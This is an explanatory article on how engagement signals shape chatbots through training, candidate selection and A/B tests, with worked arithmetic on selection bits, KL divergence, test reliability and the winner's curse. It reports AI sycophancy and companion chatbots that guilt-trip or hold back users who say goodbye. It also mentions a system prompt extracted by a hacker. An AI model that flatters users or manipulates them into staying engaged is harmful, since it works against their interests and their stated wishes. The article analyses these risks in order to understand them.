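# How much optimization pressure model selection and A/B tests on engagement exert

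## How engagement data reaches a chatbot: training, choosing and launching

A chatbot such as ChatGPT consists of a large language model, which is a program that produces text, and the app around it. The model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that engineers set by training. Companies that run chatbots also record engagement signals, which are data on how people use the chatbot, such as which replies get a thumbs-up, how long conversations run and who comes back the next day.

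A company can use these signals in two ways. It can train on them, adjusting the weights so that the model produces more of whatever raised the signals. Or it can build several versions of the chatbot and, without changing their weights, ship the one whose users engaged most. Both exert optimization pressure, meaning they move the shipped chatbot away from the one the company would have shipped without looking at the signals. The amount of pressure matters because some of what keeps people talking to a chatbot doesn't benefit them.

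### One update from start to finish

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

An update starts from a pre-trained base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing but has no consistent way of answering people. Engineers first fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. This is called gradient training because it changes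 the weights in thousands of small steps, each following the gradient, which is the direction that would raise the score fastest.

People can't rate every response in such a run by hand, so reward models do much of the rating. A reward model is a separate model that engineers train on past ratings or reactions to predict what rating a new response would get. OpenAI says it wants its reward signals to cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model.

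Training usually produces more than one model. The software saves copies of the weights as it runs, called checkpoints, and teams try different training recipes side by side. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of a single update and kept only the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A candidate is any finished version that a company could release.

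Candidates then go through review. Offline evaluations run a candidate on fixed sets of test prompts, without live users, to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality. Staff experts also talk to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, though in spring 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

The last test is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to different candidates, or to a candidate and the current model, and compares how the groups behave on average. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the models. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns.

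Meta has published more of the arithmetic. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their tests typically gave each group 10% of traffic and ran for a week. The team then computed two numbers per group:

- **Engagement breadth** is the average share of the test period on which users were active. If the unit is a day, someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7.
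- **Engagement depth** is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all.

A candidate model that drives away casual users can raise the average depth of engagement, because only heavy users are still counted.

After the A/B test, people decide whether to launch the model. At OpenAI, they weighed all the evidence without a fixed formula, so good numbers from users could outweigh the unease of expert testers, as happened in April 2025.

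### Where engagement gets in

Engagement can enter this process at three points, and only the earliest of them touches the weights.

Engagement data can serve as a reward during training. A company cannot run gradient training directly on "users came back more often", because no formula connects that outcome to the model's weights. Instead, it trains a reward model to predict some user reaction, then trains the chatbot using those predictions as the reward. Nie and colleagues built reward models for several reactions, including whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up.

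Engagement data can also be used to build an offline score that screens candidates before any user meets them. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* that an engagement result at Meta takes seven days, and a typical experiment can evaluate only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare. They therefore use a classifier that estimates, from a conversation and the chatbot's reply, how likely the user is to return within six hours. Each candidate answers the same 4,832 test cases, the classifier scores the answers, and a formula turns the average score and a few other facts about the candidate into a predicted change in engagement. In 113 comparisons from later experiments, the method made 75 firm predictions. Live tests confirmed 58 of them, contradicted none, and found no clear difference in the other 17. The predictions were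 less accurate when the two models were similarly capable, as they usually are when a team is choosing among checkpoints of one model. Meta uses the score to decide which candidates to A/B test, and still relies on the A/B test as evidence for launch.

Engagement can also be the metric that decides an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI.

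Screening and A/B testing are both forms of selection, which means choosing among finished candidates by a score without changing their weights. Suppose a company has four candidates, and one of them happens to end most replies with a follow-up question. If follow-up questions bring people back, an A/B test on return visits will tend to favor that candidate. The test won't make it ask more questions, and couldn't have produced the habit if none of the four had it. Gradient training on the same signal would strengthen the habit a little at every step. The difference is in how the score is used, since the same reward model can be used for both selection and training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta using one reward model in both ways when it trained on heart reactions.

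Selection doesn't require a new model, because a company can also change the system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that it places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Fortune (2025) printed a line that a hacker claimed to have extracted from ChatGPT's system prompt: "Try to match the user's vibe". Rewriting a sentence like that quickly changes the chatbot's manner for everyone. OpenAI once reduced a model's bad behavior overnight by editing the prompt, while restoring the older model took about a day.

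A company can therefore run A/B tests on prompts just as it does on models, and much more often. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did this with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, AI agents analyzed recent conversations and drafted up to three new system prompts. Clinical experts reviewed the drafts, and an A/B test of about 48 hours compared them with the prompt then in use. The team rejected any prompt that did worse on offline checks for safety or sycophancy. Of the rest, the prompt with the largest gain in next-day return visits replaced the old one. In one round, no new prompt beat the old one, so the team kept it.

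### Fast signals and slow ones

Some engagement signals take much longer to arrive than others. A reaction to a single message arrives within moments and can be tied to that message, but reactions are rare. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages got a heart. It takes a few minutes to learn whether the user writes back.

Conversation length can't be measured until the conversation ends, and it is harder to interpret because it depends on every message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who were often very heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is a correlation, so romantic talk may prolong conversations, or people who are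 already inclined to talk for a long time may be more likely to turn romantic. In either case, a company that simply rewarded length would favor romantic messages.

Return visits take even longer to measure, six hours for Meta's offline classifier and a day for Ash. Retention, the share of users who are still active a fixed time after they first used the product, takes the longest. Han and colleagues count users as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day, so the full measurement takes two weeks. By then, users may have read hundreds of replies, changed jobs or tried a competitor, and there is no obvious way to tell which reply kept them active. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model well than reactions.

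Training a chatbot to increase retention is harder, but possible. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a training method in which a model reads a whole finished dialogue and estimates the probability that the user will return. Retention can therefore influence the chatbot's weights through training, but selection is more direct because an A/B test only has to count the users who came back.

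### When engagement comes from influencing the user

Return visits are often a sign that a chatbot served its user well, and if they always were, none of this would be worrying. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent, and that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Li and colleagues, however, point out that their own measure doesn't distinguish users who return within six hours because the chatbot helped from those who return because it failed to help and they still have the problem.

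User-influencing behavior is chatbot behavior that raises a metric by changing what users feel, believe or habitually do, rather than by helping them do what they came to do. Sycophancy is one example when flattery brings users back.

A chatbot that pressures users to stay after they say goodbye is clearly working against what they have just said they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 1,200 real farewells from the six most-downloaded companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner, and found manipulative replies to 43% of them. The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025) later gave the share as 37%. One such reply began "You're leaving already?" Others ignored the goodbye or described the character grabbing the user by the arm. According to the Harvard Gazette's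 *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), people who received these replies stayed longer and sent more messages than a control group. Some participants also felt angry or guilty, so the same reply might lengthen today's conversation but lead the user to quit the app next month. Whether an A/B test favors such replies could therefore depend on whether the company measures conversation length or retention.

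Suppose a chatbot is both warm and useful. It explains statistics well, remembers that the user had an exam on Tuesday, and asks how it went. The user comes back every evening, perhaps for the explanations or perhaps because they feel that somebody is waiting for them. The user may not know which, and the warmth might even be part of why the teaching works. The company's logs record the return visit the same way whatever the reason.

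Zhu and colleagues defend next-day retention as a target partly because Ash users who engage more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. That is a reasonable argument for a product that can only help people who open it. But people who are getting better may be more likely to keep using Ash, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence that an extra visit helps.

### Two intuitions about choosing

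Most people would agree that training a chatbot hard on engagement risks teaching it to manipulate. Opinions split over choosing.

On one view, a choice among a few finished models is far too coarse to teach manipulation. To keep a user who wants to leave, a chatbot has to recognize a goodbye and respond at the right moment with words that produce guilt. Thousands of small corrections during training could build that skill, but picking one of three finished candidates could not, because the choice doesn't change the model that is picked.

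On the opposite view, choosing between candidates by engagement at every launch is a slow version of training on engagement. Language models already learn flattery and guilt-tripping from human writing, so selection only has to keep favoring the candidates that show slightly more of them. The eight rounds of prompt selection on Ash raised next-day retention by an estimated 13%, without anyone adjusting the model's weights in response to the test results. This is evidence that repeated selection can raise a metric, but not that it led to manipulation, since the new prompts had passed a check for sycophancy and may simply have made Ash better at its job.

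Even if choosing between candidate models once shapes a chatbot very little, fifty such choices could add up to a worrying effect. Whether they do depends on how much each choice contributes and whether a habit that helps a candidate get chosen for one launch persists in the candidates for the next, so that selection can build on it.

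## What a bit of selection is

How much a choice contributes is usually measured in bits. One bit of selection halves the set of candidates, so picking one candidate out of eight takes three bits, from eight to four to two to one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a general version of this in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank every possible outcome from worst to best. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one you got, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The smaller that fraction, the smaller the target you hit. Optimization power is the negative logarithm of the fraction:

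optimization power in bits = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Someone who gets the second-best of eight possible outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which is two bits of selection. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because good outcomes can be extremely rare. In Yudkowsky's example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion tries.

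The number of bits depends on which outcomes count as possible. If every setting of a model's billions of weights counted, any working chatbot would represent an enormous number of bits, nearly all of them due to its training. MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) handles this with a default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be if nobody had acted. For selection on engagement, a sensible default is a random draw from the pool, meaning the candidates that a company's teams tend to produce, since that is roughly what would ship if nobody looked at the engagement score.

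Bits don't measure effort or consequences. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporize the coin and then surround a star with machinery to keep checking that the coin is gone. It would score only about one bit, because an ordinary toss avoids heads half the time.

### Three numbers for one choice

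A company that uses best-of-n selection draws n candidates from its pool and ships the one with the highest engagement score. Three different numbers can describe this choice, and they are easy to confuse. We assume for now that the scores are exact, without the noise of a real A/B test.

The simplest measure of selection is log₂ n, the number of bits needed to identify the winner from a list of n candidates. It equals Yudkowsky's measure if those candidates are the only possible outcomes, because only one of the n is at least as good as the best. No rule for choosing one of n candidates can use more than log₂ n bits.

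But naming the winner of a pair takes a full bit, even though a quarter of the time both candidates, and so the winner, come from the worse half of the pool. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a best-of-n winner beats a fresh, unselected draw at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is two times in three for a pair.

The KL divergence captures this better by measuring how far the distribution of what ships has moved from that of the pool. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each candidate's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

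The formula for best-of-n takes only a few steps to derive if scores vary continuously, so that no two candidates tie:

1. Give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the pool that it beats. An unselected draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range.
2. The winner ranks below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ.
3. The winner's probability density at rank u is the slope of that curve, n·uⁿ⁻¹. An unselected draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of new to old probability. With five candidates, a model at the very top of the pool becomes five times as likely to ship, and a model in the middle becomes about a third as likely.
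4. The average logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n−1) × (the average of ln u among winners). That last average works out to −1/n.

The result is:

KL divergence in nats = ln n − (n−1)/n

For a pair, this is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, much less than the one bit needed to name the winner. As n grows, the gap between this quantity and the information needed to name the winner approaches one nat.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had for years treated as always exact, is only an upper bound and can be far too high when there are few distinct outcomes. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples makes the better output nearly certain, but its probability can at most double from 50%. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds one bit, even with a hundred samples, where the formula gives 5.22 bits. Mroueh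 (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that the formula is exact for continuous scores without ties.

Both cases come up when a company chooses a chatbot. Two checkpoints almost never have identical weights or identical scores, so the formula is close to exact for which checkpoint ships. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the shipped chatbot ends its replies with a follow-up question, the formula gives only an upper bound, because grouping candidates by one habit can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

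The third number is the winner's lead over the pool's average score, measured in standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average. This section assumes the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the expected lead, but the integral rarely simplifies. In *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, Michelen (2019) lists the exact values for two to five candidates, starting with 1/√π ≈ 0.56 for two, and notes that nobody seems to know a closed formula for any number of candidates n. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a good approximation, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴.

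| Candidates (n) | Bits to name the winner | KL divergence, in bits | Winner's expected lead, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 3.37 | about 2.0 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 2.51 |

Mroueh proved that if scores are normally distributed or have thinner tails, no method that moves the distribution by a given KL divergence can raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, with KL in nats. For a hundred candidates, the limit is 2.69 and best-of-n reaches 2.51. For two candidates, the limit is 0.62 and best-of-n reaches 0.56. Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible gain in every row of the table, so a better method couldn't get much more from the same KL divergence.

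### Why each further bit costs more

Each further bit of selection requires twice as many candidates and adds less than the one before. Going from one candidate to two gains 0.56 standard deviations, going from two to four gains another 0.47, and going from four to eight gains another 0.39. A company that goes from 50 candidates to 100 has to build and test 50 more chatbots to gain another 0.26. Going from a hundred candidates to a million raises the lead from 2.5 to about 4.9.

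This is because very high scores are rare in a bell curve. For large n, the expected lead approaches √(2 ln n), which grows extremely slowly.

John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) makes the same point about hiring. An employer who wants someone in the top half at each of k unrelated skills has to test around 2ᵏ people to find one. Testing everyone alive would give at most about 34 bits of selection. Wentworth contrasts this with training, where the effort needed to teach someone k skills grows roughly in proportion to k.

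So far this section has covered only gains in the score used for selection. If that score is a proxy for what the company cares about, returns can diminish faster. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested this on 1,600 summaries that several people had rated. They used one person's ratings as the score and the average of the other raters' as the real goal. They found that under weak selection, the gain in the real goal starts out proportional to the square root of the KL divergence and to how closely the score tracks the goal. But in all 32 combinations of rater and quality, the gain fell below that square-root curve by a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, about half of what choosing between two candidates produces.

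### Near-copies, pass marks and mixed criteria

Real launches are often messier than picking the top score from a varied pool.

Suppose a company's five candidates are checkpoints saved within an hour of each other. Naming the winner still takes 2.32 bits, and as long as the scores differ, the KL divergence is still 1.17 bits. But the standard deviation in the last column is now tiny. If next-day return rates in a pool have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of five should beat the average by 2.3 points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, the gain should be about 0.12 points, which no user would notice.

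The same thing happens, less visibly, whenever candidates share a base model and most of their training. Whatever they share raises or lowers all their scores together, and selection can only act on the differences. If every pair of candidates has scores with a correlation of 0.99, the lead is multiplied by √(1 − 0.99), which cuts it to a tenth. Choosing the best of 27 then gains only 0.2 standard deviations, measured across all the chatbots the company might have built. Correlation can't increase the lead much, because the expected maximum of n normally distributed scores with a common average is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above that average, however the scores are correlated, as *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks, notes.

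MacDermott makes a related objection, that Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. Getting the second-best of three outcomes counts the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst, though it should arguably count for more in the first case. MacDermott looked for a version that accounts for the size of the improvement but didn't find a satisfactory one. For choosing chatbots, the practical answer is to report how much the candidates in the pool vary alongside the bits.

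Instead of shipping the top scorer, a company may test candidates one by one and ship the first that reaches a pass mark. Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL divergence is then exactly ln(1/pass rate) nats, or log₂(1/pass rate) bits. A test that half the pool passes applies one bit. A safety check that 95% of candidates pass applies 0.07 bits, however long or expensive the check is.

Accepting the first candidate that scores above the median takes two tries on average and gives an expected lead of 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for picking the best of two. A pass mark can therefore raise scores more efficiently when testing has to be limited. But it moves the distribution by one bit, while picking the best of four moves it by only 0.92 bits and gives a lead of 1.03, so the improvement from a given number of bits depends on the selection rule.

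A pass mark can also limit the pressure that a large test exerts. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* analyzes one such rule: test N candidates, keep the top 1/M, and ship one of those at random. A company that ships a random candidate from the top half applies about one bit of selection, whether it tests a hundred candidates or a thousand.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a softer rule in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, one that picks at random but gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. They found that this helps most when the score is a poor guide to what is wanted. The rule may also describe a launch meeting more accurately, since people there look at the engagement numbers and sometimes overrule them.

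Companies also choose on several criteria at once, so the bits of selection are divided among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team trains 32 versions of an update, keeps the four that do best on tests of intelligence and safety, and ships whichever of the four retains the most users. Narrowing 32 to four takes three bits, and picking one of four takes two. Only the last two bits are selection on retention, so counting all five would overstate it.

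The criteria may not be independent, though. If smarter models also retain more users, some of the first three bits of selection raised retention, even though nobody looked at retention until the end. If safer models retain fewer users, selecting for safety lowered it.

A team might instead add the scores on all criteria into one total. With four unrelated criteria of equal weight, the best of five candidates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 0.58 above it on each criterion. Giving engagement more weight increases the selection on engagement and reduces it on every other criterion.

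### What the pool allows

Bits measure how much selection a company applied, but not what options it had to choose from. For a worrying behavior, the options can matter more than the amount of selection.

Selection can't produce a candidate better than the best one in the pool, and it has only limited power to find rare ones. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves that choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n, even when scores tie. Suppose that one chatbot candidate in a thousand makes users feel guilty for leaving, and that one that does always wins the A/B test. Choosing the best of five candidates then raises the chance of shipping such a chatbot from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200.

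If a quarter of the candidates do it, perhaps because they all learned from the same human writing, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the five does, in which case one that does wins. The company still runs the same test on five candidates, so it still applies 2.32 bits.

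## How noise in an A/B test weakens selection

The calculations so far assumed that a company knows every candidate's exact score. An A/B test only estimates the score from a sample of users, and some candidates get luckier samples than others.

The five near-identical checkpoints in the earlier example have next-day return rates with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With exact scores, the winner's lead over the pool's average was about 0.12 points. If the company instead tests each checkpoint on 5,000 users, about 40% of whom come back, the winner will appear to lead by 0.8 points on average. Its real lead will average less than 0.02 points, because the test selects almost entirely for the luckiest sample of users.

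### How many users a retention test needs

Each user either comes back or doesn't, so a retention rate behaves like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the true rate is p, the rate measured among n users typically misses it by the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

With 50,000 users and 40% retention, the standard error of the measured retention rate is 0.22 percentage points. Halving this error takes four times as many users. An A/B test compares two such rates, each with its own error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or 0.31 points.

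Companies usually call a difference significant if two identical candidates would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time. That puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors. They also want enough power, which is the probability that a real difference of a given size will cross the threshold. For 80% power, the real difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting the difference δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a formula that Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) derive in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*:

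users per arm ≈ 15.7 × p(1−p)/δ²

At 40% retention, an A/B test needs about 150,000 users in each group to detect a difference of half a percentage point. Detecting a tenth of a point takes about 3.8 million per group, because a difference five times smaller needs 25 times as many users.

Differences in online tests are usually small. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) draws on thousands of experiments and reports that improvements are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. These are relative changes, so a 1% improvement on 40% retention is 0.4 percentage points, which takes about 235,000 users per arm to detect. Most of this evidence comes from changes to websites and apps, though, and replacing a whole language model could plausibly have a larger effect.

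Chatbot tests vary widely in size. Meta usually gives each arm 10% of traffic, a compromise that Nie and colleagues struck between statistical power, risk and engineering speed. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used much smaller tests to compare companion chatbots on 30-day retention, with 5,000 new users per model according to a figure caption, or at least 10,000 according to the main text. If 10% of users stayed for 30 days, a test with 5,000 users per arm would have 80% power only for differences of at least 1.7 percentage points, about a sixth of the retention rate. That may have been adequate for models that ranged from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters and could differ a great deal, but the test would be far too small to compare two checkpoints of one model.

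Counting messages instead of users makes a test look more precise than it is. Han and colleagues compared models on heart reactions using a million prompts per arm. One model raised the rate of heart reactions by 28% and another by 9.7%, from a baseline of 0.1%. The first increase is almost six standard errors, but the second is only 2.1, just past the threshold for significance. These standard errors are correct only if the prompts are independent. If some users send dozens of messages and give out hearts freely, the prompts aren't independent and the true standard error is larger. If it were 9% larger, the 9.7% increase would no longer be significant.

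### What significance does and doesn't tell a company

The chance that a significant result is real can be much lower than the 95% people easily assume. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements and 900 do nothing. With 80% power, it finds 80 of the real improvements. About 2.5% of the useless ideas also show a significant gain by luck, which adds 22 or 23 false successes, or 22% of the total. If the tests have only 20% power, the company finds 20 real improvements but still gets 22 or 23 false ones, so 53% of the successes are false. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* gives these figures for companies where one idea in ten succeeds, a rate reported for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix.

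Testing several candidates increases the risk. If a company tests five candidates in separate experiments, and all five are exactly as good as the current model, there is a 23% chance that at least one will differ significantly from it. GitHub's engineers tested models for its coding assistant this way, calculating significance separately for each experiment without adjusting for the number of candidates or metrics (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026).

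The same paper warns that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two models are equivalent. This matters when a company checks a candidate model for harm, because a test that finds no significant rise in complaints about manipulation may have had too few users to detect one.

An A/B test can exert selection even when its results aren't statistically significant. When Zhu and colleagues tested prompts for Ash, they chose the one with the largest measured gain. They also calculated each new prompt's chance of truly beating the current one, but used it only as a diagnostic. Suppose three new prompts are exactly as good as the current one and all four arms are the same size. Each prompt is equally likely to come first, so three times out of four the company will replace its prompt for no real gain. If the prompts do differ, the same rule favors the better ones, even if none of the differences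 is significant.

### Reliability and the breeder's equation

How strongly a noisy test selects depends on how much of the variation in measured scores is real. Reliability is that share:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The true variance is the square of the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and the noise variance is the square of the standard error. Reliability ranges from 0, where selection is random, to 1, where the scores are exact.

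Even a huge test can be unreliable if the candidates hardly differ. A typical test on Microsoft's search engine Bing had 20 million users, according to *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019). The true effects of new features on a key metric had a standard deviation of 0.0182%, and the standard error was 0.0224%, so the reliability was about 0.4. Reliability was lower still for long-run engagement. In *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), the results of 1,466 Bing experiments on two such measures varied no more than they would from noise alone. Bing's engineers considered these measures more important than short-run ones, but mostly based their decisions on the short-run ones because they could detect changes in them.

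Animal and plant breeders have long dealt with noisy selection. A cow that gives a lot of milk may have good genes, or may just have had good feed and a mild summer. Breeders therefore use the breeder's equation to predict how much real improvement selection will bring, which *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* states as selection intensity times accuracy times the standard deviation of the true values. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the winners are above the average (1.16 for the best of five), and accuracy is the correlation between true and estimated values.

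For an A/B test, accuracy is the square root of reliability, which gives:

true gain = selection intensity × √reliability × true spread

The true spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' true retention rates. The formula follows from a few steps if true scores and noise are both normally distributed:

1. The winner's measured lead is the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the measured scores.
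2. Noise widens the measured scores, so their standard deviation is the true spread divided by √reliability.
3. On average, only part of any measured lead is real, and that part equals the reliability. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) use the same rule in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* to pull a measured effect back toward the average of earlier ideas.
4. Multiplying the measured lead by the reliability leaves intensity × √reliability × true spread.

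The gain from selection is proportional to the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.25 still gives half the gain of a perfectly reliable one.

Choosing on one trait also shifts any other trait that goes along with it, which breeders call a correlated response. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* calculates it by multiplying the direct response by the genetic correlation between the two traits, with everything in standard deviations. For a chatbot trait such as flattery, the equivalent is:

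shift in the trait, in its own SDs = selection intensity × √reliability × correlation with true retention

This shift can happen even if nobody measures or thinks about flattery, and even if flattery doesn't itself improve retention. If the training recipes that make a model more capable also make it more flattering, choosing the model that retains more users will favor flattery.

### An example with five variants

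In a hypothetical test, a company tries five variants of a chatbot on 50,000 users each. Average retention is 40%, and the variants' true retention rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The variants also differ in a trait that influences users, such as how strongly they hint that they will miss the user, and this trait correlates at 0.5 with true retention.

The true variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the noise variance is 0.22², or about 0.048. The reliability is 0.09/0.138, or about 0.65, and its square root is 0.81. The expected gain in retention is 1.16 × 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.28 points, compared with 0.35 points if the company knew every variant's true rate. The trait shifts by 1.16 × 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.47 standard deviations, from the middle of the pool to about the 68th percentile.

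Selecting on this test's results achieves 81% of the gain possible with perfect information, although the test is far too small by the usual standards. With 50,000 users per arm, it has 80% power only for differences of about 0.87 points, nearly three times the true spread, so most comparisons between two variants won't be significant. The company's choice still changes both retention and the trait, even though the test hasn't shown which variant is best.

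The next table shows the same example with smaller and larger tests.

| Users per arm | Reliability | Winner's measured lead, in points | Winner's real lead, in points | Shift in the trait, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 50,000 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 500,000 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Cutting the test from 50,000 users per arm to 5,000 lowers its reliability by three quarters but only halves the real gain and the shift in the trait. Raising it to 500,000 increases both by about a fifth. Once a test is fairly reliable, more users can't add much, and the company would need more variants, or more varied ones, to select more strongly.

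These figures are averages over many imagined launches. In a single launch with 50,000 users per arm, there is roughly a 12% chance that the winner's true retention is below the pool's average, and a 31% chance that it has less of the user-influencing trait than the average variant. With 5,000 users per arm, these chances rise to about 31% and 41%.

### The winner's curse

In the table, the winner of the smallest test has the largest measured lead, 0.88 points, which is more than six times its real lead. This effect is called the winner's curse. A candidate that comes first has usually been lucky as well as good, so its measured score overstates its true one.

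*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that picking the highest of several estimates creates an upward bias even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85 purely by luck. Real differences between the options reduce this bias but don't quickly remove it. According to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007), if the options' true values are one standard error apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average.

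*Power Analysis is Essential* describes an extreme case in which an experiment with 919 visits to a website found that replacing square corners with rounded ones increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated it on three websites, with about two million users or more on each. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was significant.

A company can choose quite well among the variants in an A/B test while badly overestimating how much it has gained. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this overstatement from regret, which is how much the company loses by not picking the truly best option. In the five-variant example with 50,000 users per arm, the test overstates the winner's lead by 0.15 points on average, but the regret is only 0.07 points. With 5,000 users per arm, the overstatement is 0.74 points and the regret is 0.21.

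That misjudgment can affect a launch decision when people weigh engagement against other evidence. If expert testers say a candidate feels manipulative, a reported gain of 0.88 points is a stronger argument for overruling them than the 0.14 points the company will probably get.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) address the problem at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They note that when a company uses one experiment both to pick the winner and to measure its effect, the usual confidence intervals are also no longer valid. They use a form of shrinkage, which pulls estimates toward values that earlier experiments make plausible. Another remedy is to test the winner again on new users. In the simplest case, where every arm has the same number of users and the company shrinks every score by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, so the company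 gets a more accurate estimate but applies the same selection and ships the same candidate.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with a limited number of users can test a few candidates precisely or many candidates roughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) found that the better strategy depends on how common very large effects are. If they are about as rare as in a bell curve, a few large tests work best. If the distribution has very fat tails, so that a handful of candidates are worth far more than the rest, testing many candidates on fewer users each works better. The big successes stand out even in a rough test, so the main risk is not testing them.

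Bing's short-run metrics had very fat tails. The 2018 draft estimated that a test on one million users would deliver 75% of the value of a test on 20 million, and that testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would raise the total gain by about 18%. The two measures of long-run engagement had thinner tails, and the draft concluded that tests on some such metrics "should stay big".

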